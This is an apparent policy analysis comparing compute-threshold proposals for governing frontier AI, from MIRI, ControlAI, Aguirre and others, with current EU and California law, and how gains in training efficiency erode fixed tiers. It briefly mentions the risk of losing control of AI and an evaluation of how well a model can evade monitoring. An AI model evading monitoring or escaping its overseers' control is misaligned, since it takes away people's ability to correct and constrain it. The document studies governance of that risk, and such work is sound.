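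A company could obey all three plans by following the strictest. If it kept to MIRI's cap, it would never train a model large enough for ControlAI's training licence or Aguirre's compute registry, so almost no models would fall into either tier.

These tiers wouldn't be completely empty, because MIRI's technical body could exempt safe activities such as medical technology from the cap. An exempt medical model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need a licence under ControlAI's plan and registration under Aguirre's. At 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the plans would conflict, because MIRI's could allow the model but Aguirre's cap has no medical exception. This is the only case in which Aguirre's plan is stricter than MIRI's.

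The results also change if the company uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train an existing model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, further. MIRI would still require approval from inspectors. Aguirre would add the compute from the original training, which brings the total to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model would go into the registry. The company would take on no new duties in the EU, because the extra training uses far less than a third of the original compute. ControlAI might require an application licence, depending on whether Llama had a licence and how much the extra training improved the model.

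### What other comparisons found

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that they generally begin to regulate at lower levels than laws do. The lowest thresholds in the proposals they list are:

- 10^21 FLOP in Miotti's treaty draft
- 10^23 in a treaty by Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*
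- 10^24 in a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues
- 10^25 in a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI.

The review compares these with the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047. The pattern exists but has an exception, since PauseAI and the EU use the same number.

Some of these treaties also have a tier that the newer plans lack, reserved for an international laboratory. Bilge would let only a single such laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others includes a similar laboratory, but it sorts models by whether their risk is "tolerable" or "unacceptable" and sets no compute levels.

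The plans would also treat the $5 million run differently. Trager's would require a licence for it, and Bilge's would allow only the joint laboratory to carry it out. The run would fall below PauseAI's compute threshold, although PauseAI also considers a model's number of parameters and whether its developers expect it to surpass GPT-4.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a single threshold, with no exemption for an international laboratory. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and audit models above it during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure development paused. This plan would avoid having to match one plan's tiers to another's, but developers would find it harder to predict the outcome, because audits of two training runs of the same size could reach different results.

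*How to Catch a GPU* covers eight newer proposals. Four set compute thresholds, and the other four concentrate on verification. Their bans start at 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP. The 10^25 ban, from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, starts at the same level where ControlAI and Aguirre begin to regulate training by compute.

In the tier just below its ban, Aguirre's plan would only have an agency keep a register of training runs, while MIRI's would let inspectors refuse a run. *How to Catch a GPU* describes roughly the reverse, calling Aguirre's tier a licensing regime and MIRI's a monitoring regime.

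### Why the plans disagree

MIRI, ControlAI and Aguirre all want to prevent superintelligence, but they disagree about how much other AI development to give up. Aguirre (2023) proposed hard limits on compute so that companies could focus on AI that people can control, including some general-purpose systems. A cap above the largest existing models leaves room for that work, but MIRI puts its cap below them as a precaution.

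Lawmakers generally have the more modest goal of supervising a few large developers while they continue their work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed a federal framework with the same goal. It would start at 10^26 FLOP and deliberately cover only a handful of well-resourced companies. The government could still ask a court to halt development if a serious threat remained. Lowering the threshold to 10^22 FLOP would defeat the framework's purpose by adding many small developers.

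The caps in Aguirre's essay and MIRI's draft differ by a factor of a thousand, and their dates explain only a small part of that gap. The essay came out in March 2025 and the draft in November. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, those eight months account for a factor of about two.

Dates matter more for a cap like Aguirre's, which has to stay above the largest existing model. But a higher cap can also reflect a change of goal. Miotti's 2023 draft set its ban at 10^24 FLOP, well below GPT-4's training compute. The 10^27 FLOP attributed to *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti later co-wrote, was above every model of the time. The growth of models doesn't explain the increase, because the first cap was already below the frontier.

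Two plans with the same compute threshold can also differ in effect. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 could produce a model that would have taken about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2023. At that rate, MIRI's cap allowed more capable models on the day it was published than Miotti's had two years earlier.

The plans disagree most deeply about what is dangerous. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because such systems might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Aguirre's cap would probably still allow such AI, because the plan leaves expert-level AI to its other rules. ControlAI shares Scher and colleagues' concern but would ban automating AI research itself, however much compute is used.

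The plans also differ on whether anyone can tell that a powerful model is safe, which regulators must be able to do for licensing to work. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. That supports MIRI's doubts about licensing, though it doesn't show that 10^24 is the right threshold for a ban.

### What negotiators could settle

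Differences that exist only because the thresholds date from different years would be the easiest to remove. Negotiators could update every threshold to the same year and adopt one method of counting compute. All three plans present their figures as provisional.

Ordinary legislation could also remove some differences between laws. A frontier AI developer's blueprint would write recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That would give American developers one set of rules, but it wouldn't bring those rules closer to MIRI's.

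Bargaining could narrow the differences in goals. For example, governments that value medical research might accept a low cap in return for generous exemptions. But averaging the proposed caps would be a poor way to choose one. The midpoint between 10^24 and 10^27, measured in powers of ten, is about 3 × 10^25. A ban there would permit the $5 million run and stop the $50 million one, but averaging provides no evidence that the danger starts between them.

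Evidence might settle what is dangerous, though bargaining can't. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act. One example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps people without expertise make a biological weapon. A clear result could bring governments closer to agreement on that risk. No comparable test exists for superintelligence, because running one would require building it.

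Negotiators could still agree on who has to provide evidence about a model's safety. Righetti expects that policymakers will need proof that a model is dangerous before they intervene, whereas Miotti and Akash Wasil, co-author of the 2023 treaty, think developers should have to show that it is safe. A government can choose between these rules before anyone knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

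### Could the plans be stages of one policy?

Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could lead to their agreement and beyond it, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China begin with joint promises, hardware tracking and research on verification. In the second stage, they notify each other before major training runs and deployments above a threshold they have yet to agree. They also exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering purpose, abilities, hardware and data-centre locations but not parameters or algorithms.

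In the third stage, they negotiate the training ban and test ways to verify how chips are used. They put the agreement into effect in the fourth stage. The fifth is for solving the problems that make superintelligence unsafe, and in the sixth the world builds superintelligence.

These stages don't include a national licence like ControlAI's. Aguirre's steps also come in a different order from MIRI's, with the cap first and the international agreement last. Starting with the cap would have had little effect on companies at first, because no existing model exceeded it when Aguirre proposed it. MIRI's ban would stop work that many companies already do, and neither government is likely to accept that before it can check on the other.

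One way to combine the plans would be to take them from the least to the most restrictive:

| Step | Rules for training | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in force | EU notification above 10^25 FLOP; California duties above 10^26 | Starting point |
| Aguirre's registry and cap | Registration above 10^25; ban above 10^27 | Research models join the register; data centres report their total computation |
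| MIRI's second stage | Notice to the other government, perhaps above 10^25 | National authorities share information with a rival before training starts |
| ControlAI's licence | Licence above 10^25, with Aguirre's cap still in place | The regulator can refuse; developers submit plans for managing risk and shutting models down |
| MIRI's full agreement | Approval above 10^22; ban above 10^24 | The cap falls a thousandfold; foreign inspectors join the approval process; runs may use only approved techniques |

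The early steps fit together well because all of them could use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer would keep the same compute estimate as the requirements gradually increased. The move to licensing is the largest change, because a regulator that had only kept a register would need staff who could judge a safety plan and the legal power to reject it.

The last step would replace the licensing system rather than add another stage to it. Every run that needs ControlAI's training licence uses at least ten times the compute MIRI's cap allows, so the licences would become useless unless the technical body granted exemptions. Companies could keep using the models they had already trained, but could train each one further with only 10^23 FLOP. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 0.2% of the original amount. Companies that had spent years and billions of dollars on licensed models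 would probably fight the change.

The licensing years would also make MIRI's agreement less effective. Its limits on training work best if governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If running a licensed model turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. They also warn that waiting allows AI chips to spread and gives states time to build secret facilities.

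A better sequence for MIRI's purposes would leave out the licences and lower the cap in steps from 10^27 to 10^24 as verification improved. Scher and colleagues consider a similar sequence for hardware, in which governments might start monitoring data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty days. The drawback is that a state would know which of its smaller clusters came next and could use the time to hide them.

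Better verification may take a while. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that international proposals rely on tools that aren't ready, such as chips that measure their own computation and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. MIRI's draft would initially use on-site inspectors instead. Registration and shared notices could start before the tools or the inspectors were in place, and would give inspectors a list of sites and past runs to check.

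## Do fixed tiers still work when training becomes more efficient?

Fixed tiers work for a few years at most. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a model that would be illegal to train today could later fall into a tier with light requirements or none. At the rates researchers have estimated, the compute needed to train such a model would fall a hundredfold in roughly one to four years, enough to cross a hundredfold gap between tiers. A plan therefore needs someone who can change its thresholds or some way to slow the research that makes them outdated, and MIRI's draft has both.

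### How a capable model slips into a lower tier

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. A better algorithm might be a new model design or a better rule for adjusting the parameters. Developers might improve the data by removing junk and duplicates, so that the model learns more from each token.

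If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by the same factor every year, then:

years until a gap is used up = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly gain)

A hundredfold gap in compute lasts about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3) if training efficiency triples each year, and about 2.6 years (log 100 ÷ log 6) if it grows sixfold each year.

Under Aguirre's plan, for example, a model that takes slightly more than 10^27 FLOP to train is illegal. After 2.6 years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 10^25 FLOP, near the threshold below which even registration is not required. Under MIRI's draft, training a model with the capabilities of one just over the ban threshold would go from illegal to needing no approval in the same period.

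### How fast is training becoming more efficient?

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls the canonical paper on the subject. They compared the pre-training compute of language models from 2012 to 2023 with how well each model predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction per year. This is a good record of that period, but it ends before reasoning models and heavy post-training.

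The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and others at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Researchers often can't compare old and new models directly because the models were given different tests. The paper uses the overlaps between tests to place all the models on a single scale of ability, then estimates how much less compute later models needed for the same score. Its estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

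MIRI's own estimate is far higher, at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a trend line to the most compute-efficient models of their time. It measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how little compute a developer needs to match what another developer has already done.

A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found a 16-fold to 26-fold drop reasonable for the compute needed to reach a benchmark score, but too high for algorithmic progress alone. One possible reason is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one whose compute isn't counted in the small model's total. The distinction matters less to a regulator, because a dangerous model poses the same risk however it got under the threshold. Aguirre's counting rule would catch distilled models.

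| Yearly gain | Gap of 10 lasts | Gap of 100 lasts | Gap of 1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16× (MIRI, low end) | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60× (MIRI, high end) | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

MIRI assumed that training efficiency would improve threefold a year when it chose its cap. If efficiency improved 16-fold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after one year match a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP that used the original methods, and after two years it would match one of about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Perhaps one or two models had been trained with that much compute by mid-2025.

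There are also reasons to think the usual rates are too high, at least for small runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published estimates, with halving times of six to eight months, agree only by accident. It argues that the two estimates of training efficiency are misleading. The third concerns the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because companies distil their best models into "mini" versions.

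In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year.

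But their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they couldn't test methods that companies keep secret. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones. If so, MIRI's 10^22 threshold should go out of date more slowly than Aguirre's cap at 10^27.

None of these estimates covers late 2026, when progress may have been faster. OpenAI has published the pre-training loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so this isn't a measure of efficiency. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* adds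 that improvement on measures of ability didn't speed up as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

### Most Claude models are below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is the clearest evidence so far that a company can reach the frontier without crossing the best-known thresholds. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes post-training.

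Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so the table covers two ranges. It assumes a new model trained from scratch and sold in Europe and the United States.

| Plan or law | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Ban | Ban |
| ControlAI briefs | Training licence | No training licence |
| Aguirre | Registration, plus any duties that depend on abilities | Only duties that depend on abilities |
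| Sanders–Casar bill, at its starting threshold | Pause, then a licence | Nothing on compute grounds |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
| California SB 53 | Not a "frontier model" | Not a "frontier model" |

California's definition of a frontier model has fared worst. Within the law's first year, some of the world's most capable models were trained with too little compute to meet it. Anthropic would still have company-wide duties if even one of its models exceeded 10^26 operations. In the thread backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement leaves room for the top models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and he guesses that Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26.

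California can't correct the compute threshold without passing a new law. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly. The same round of changes excluded models below the threshold from the bill.

backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, and especially for Plan A, which would publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause couldn't last as long.

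The worry is justified for Plan A's first step, which covers only companies with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, a company just below that size could complete a 10^26 run in under ten months. Once companies with about 2,800 also had to declare their holdings, the largest undeclared owner would need nearly three years. The disclosure weakens MIRI's cluster limit less, since 16 H100s would take about 500 years to reach 10^26. Nesov replies that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26, and methods found since then cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10^26.

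### Is 10^25 too low?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover too many companies. He was responding on 30 November to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for federal safety legislation and whose company's draft bill uses that threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher. Rules meant for the most advanced AI would then cover developers of much weaker systems, and large laboratories could afford to comply more easily than small ones.

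Sacks is right that fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. If an outside evaluation costs $1 million, then at MIRI's prices it adds 10% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run and 0.1% to the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run. The problem will grow because chips get cheaper each year, which lets smaller firms afford a 10^25 FLOP run.

The claim about capability is weaker. According to Kaplan's post, published four days after Sacks spoke, most of the year's Claude models were either below the proposed threshold or less than a factor of ten above it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt most of them. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a company that trains with 10^25 FLOP today can match what required 10^27 FLOP about two and a half years ago, so its model may not be weak in any sense that matters for safety.

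Amodei argues for legislation partly because of the risks of biological attacks and of losing control of AI, neither of which depends on the size of the company. A legislator who accepts both this argument and Sacks's complaint about cost could keep the threshold at 10^25 and make compliance cheap for small firms, for instance by having the government pay for their evaluations. Anthropic's draft instead applies its duties only to large developers, which addresses the complaint about cost but could leave out a start-up with a dangerous model.

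### Abilities that training compute misses

Post-training can make a model much more capable with relatively little compute. Kaplan's post gives several examples, using an Anthropic index that combines many tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 also had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it the stronger model, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

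These comparisons are rough because the index results came from different evaluation set-ups, but the broader trend is similar. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning.

Counting post-training compute towards a threshold has limited benefit. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another fifth of that amount for reinforcement learning, the total is 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is still under California's threshold, though the model may be far more capable than before. MIRI's separate limit on further training deals with this better.

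A finished model can also do more if its operator lets it reason for longer or runs many copies together. None of this counts as training. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. Ten thousand copies, each producing 100 tokens a second, would need:

(2 × 10^11) × 100 × 10,000 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

That is one five-hundredth of the speed at which Aguirre would ban running an AI system, although ControlAI would require a licence for the data centre. Companies are quickly gaining the capacity to do this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

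These gaps are most serious for a cap, because copies of a legally trained model might together do something dangerous that one copy could not.

### Who can change the numbers, and how fast?

A threshold meant to pick out the leading models has to rise as those models grow, while one meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

The EU's threshold has the first purpose. The AI Act lets the Commission amend it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, to reflect the state of the art as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by more than half in six months. A delay of that length matters little for a reporting duty,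 especially as the Commission can designate individual models in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI needed a faster process for a ban. Their draft allows emergency changes to the thresholds that take effect at once and last 30 days while the Executive Council decides whether to keep them. This power is for sudden discoveries rather than ordinary progress, since even a sixfold yearly gain comes to only about 16% in 30 days. If someone published a method that made training ten times as efficient, the technical body could cut the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP before anyone had time to use the method. The weakness is that the United States or China could let the change lapse after 30 days because its own companies wanted the new method.

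Aguirre's agency could lower the caps too, but would have to do so often. To offset a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, it would need to cut the training cap from 10^27 to 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 2.8 × 10^25 after two. In the third year the cap would fall below the level at which registration begins. Aguirre's ban also covers the use of models, so each cut could outlaw models that developers had trained legally with older, less efficient methods. A sensible agency would exempt those models, since they would be no more dangerous than before, or apply the new cap only to new training.

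The Frontier and Horizon thresholds in the 2023 proposal rise slightly every day unless the expert board votes to cut them, and this increase multiplies with any gain in training efficiency. The proposal gives no rate, but if the thresholds rose by 0.1% a day, they would grow by 44% a year. If efficiency also tripled in that year, the permitted level of ability would rise as if compute had grown 4.3-fold. To prevent this, the board would have to notice many small improvements, even if no single one looked like a discovery that justified a vote.

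Negotiators could instead write automatic yearly cuts to the thresholds into the agreement, but they would first have to agree on how fast training efficiency improves. Over two years, the thresholds would have to fall by a factor of 9 if efficiency improves threefold a year, and by a factor of 3,600 if it improves 60-fold a year.

### Could limits on research hold a line steady?

MIRI proposes to slow the efficiency gains themselves by restricting research and keeping a whitelist of techniques. Even a partial slowdown would help. If the yearly gain fell from sixfold to 1.5-fold, a 100-fold gap would last about 11 years instead of 2.6. But MIRI's halt could go on for decades, so someone would still have to lower the cap eventually.

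The restrictions would probably work best on improvements that only appear in large runs. To find one, a researcher has to train large models, and inspectors would see the code. Improvements in data are harder to police. Patel and Han's largest runs needed about seven hours on a single H100, assuming 40% utilisation, and used a thousandth of the compute at which MIRI's approval process begins. If better data is the main source of progress, somebody could continue much of this work in private, although they would have trouble checking that the results held for large models.

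People could also use existing AI models to look for better training methods, because MIRI's draft lets those models keep running. The technical body could refuse to approve the new methods for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but a secret project wouldn't seek its approval. The restrictions would therefore slow companies that obey the agreement more than those that don't.

Secrecy can also keep inspectors from learning which methods exist, and then they can't tell how far to lower the cap. Plan A avoids this by making research public, but it then depends on finding every large cluster.

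### Triggers other than compute

Pachocki's proposal for limits based partly on pre-training loss would automatically account for better algorithms, since a more efficient run reaches the limit sooner. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. oaoage explains that a company could change its measured loss by adjusting how it trained the model or formatted the test. Companies also measure loss on different data with different code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the values. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

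Anthropic would rather combine several measurements: a model's overall abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next system. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. California is moving in a similar direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends independent testing throughout training and deployment, as well as powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap AI that designs its own successor. The recommendations it lists don't depend on a compute threshold.

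A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum describes how such a test can work. Researchers ask novices to simulate key steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and measure how much more often those with help succeed. Companies can decide in advance which result would be intolerable without stronger safeguards. The test doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient, because it measures the danger directly.

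But nobody could run a trial with human volunteers on every small model. Compute could still serve as the first filter if regulators set the threshold low enough and can add models that fall below it.

Other proposals regulate the company instead of the model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which Plan A's lead author, Larsen, co-wrote, would limit the share of a company's computing used to make AI more capable. Each company would log the work its chips do and publish how much computing goes to each purpose. In one example, research on capabilities falls from 66% of the total to 20%. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

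This would restrain algorithmic progress as well as large runs, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, while arguing that it no longer predicts a model's abilities well. But a limit set as a share of a company's compute doesn't cap the absolute size of a run. A company with a million H100s could use its 20% to complete a 10^26 run in about two weeks.

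The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 proposal, which regulates developers that spend more than a set amount each year, is simpler to check. Suppose a company does fifty training runs of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each is far below 10^25, but at MIRI's prices they cost about $100 million together, so a spending rule could cover the company while a per-run threshold would miss it. The rule could also count post-training, failed experiments and the cost of running models. It would spare the small firms that Sacks is concerned about, and a company that kept spending the same amount would stay under supervision as efficiency improved.

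A rule based on company spending would not cover a small company that caught up without spending much, and legislators would have to decide whether to count money spent on serving customers. The rule suits laws that supervise a few large developers, but it can't replace a compute cap, because a government enforcing MIRI's ban has to find anyone who spends about $1 million on a single run.
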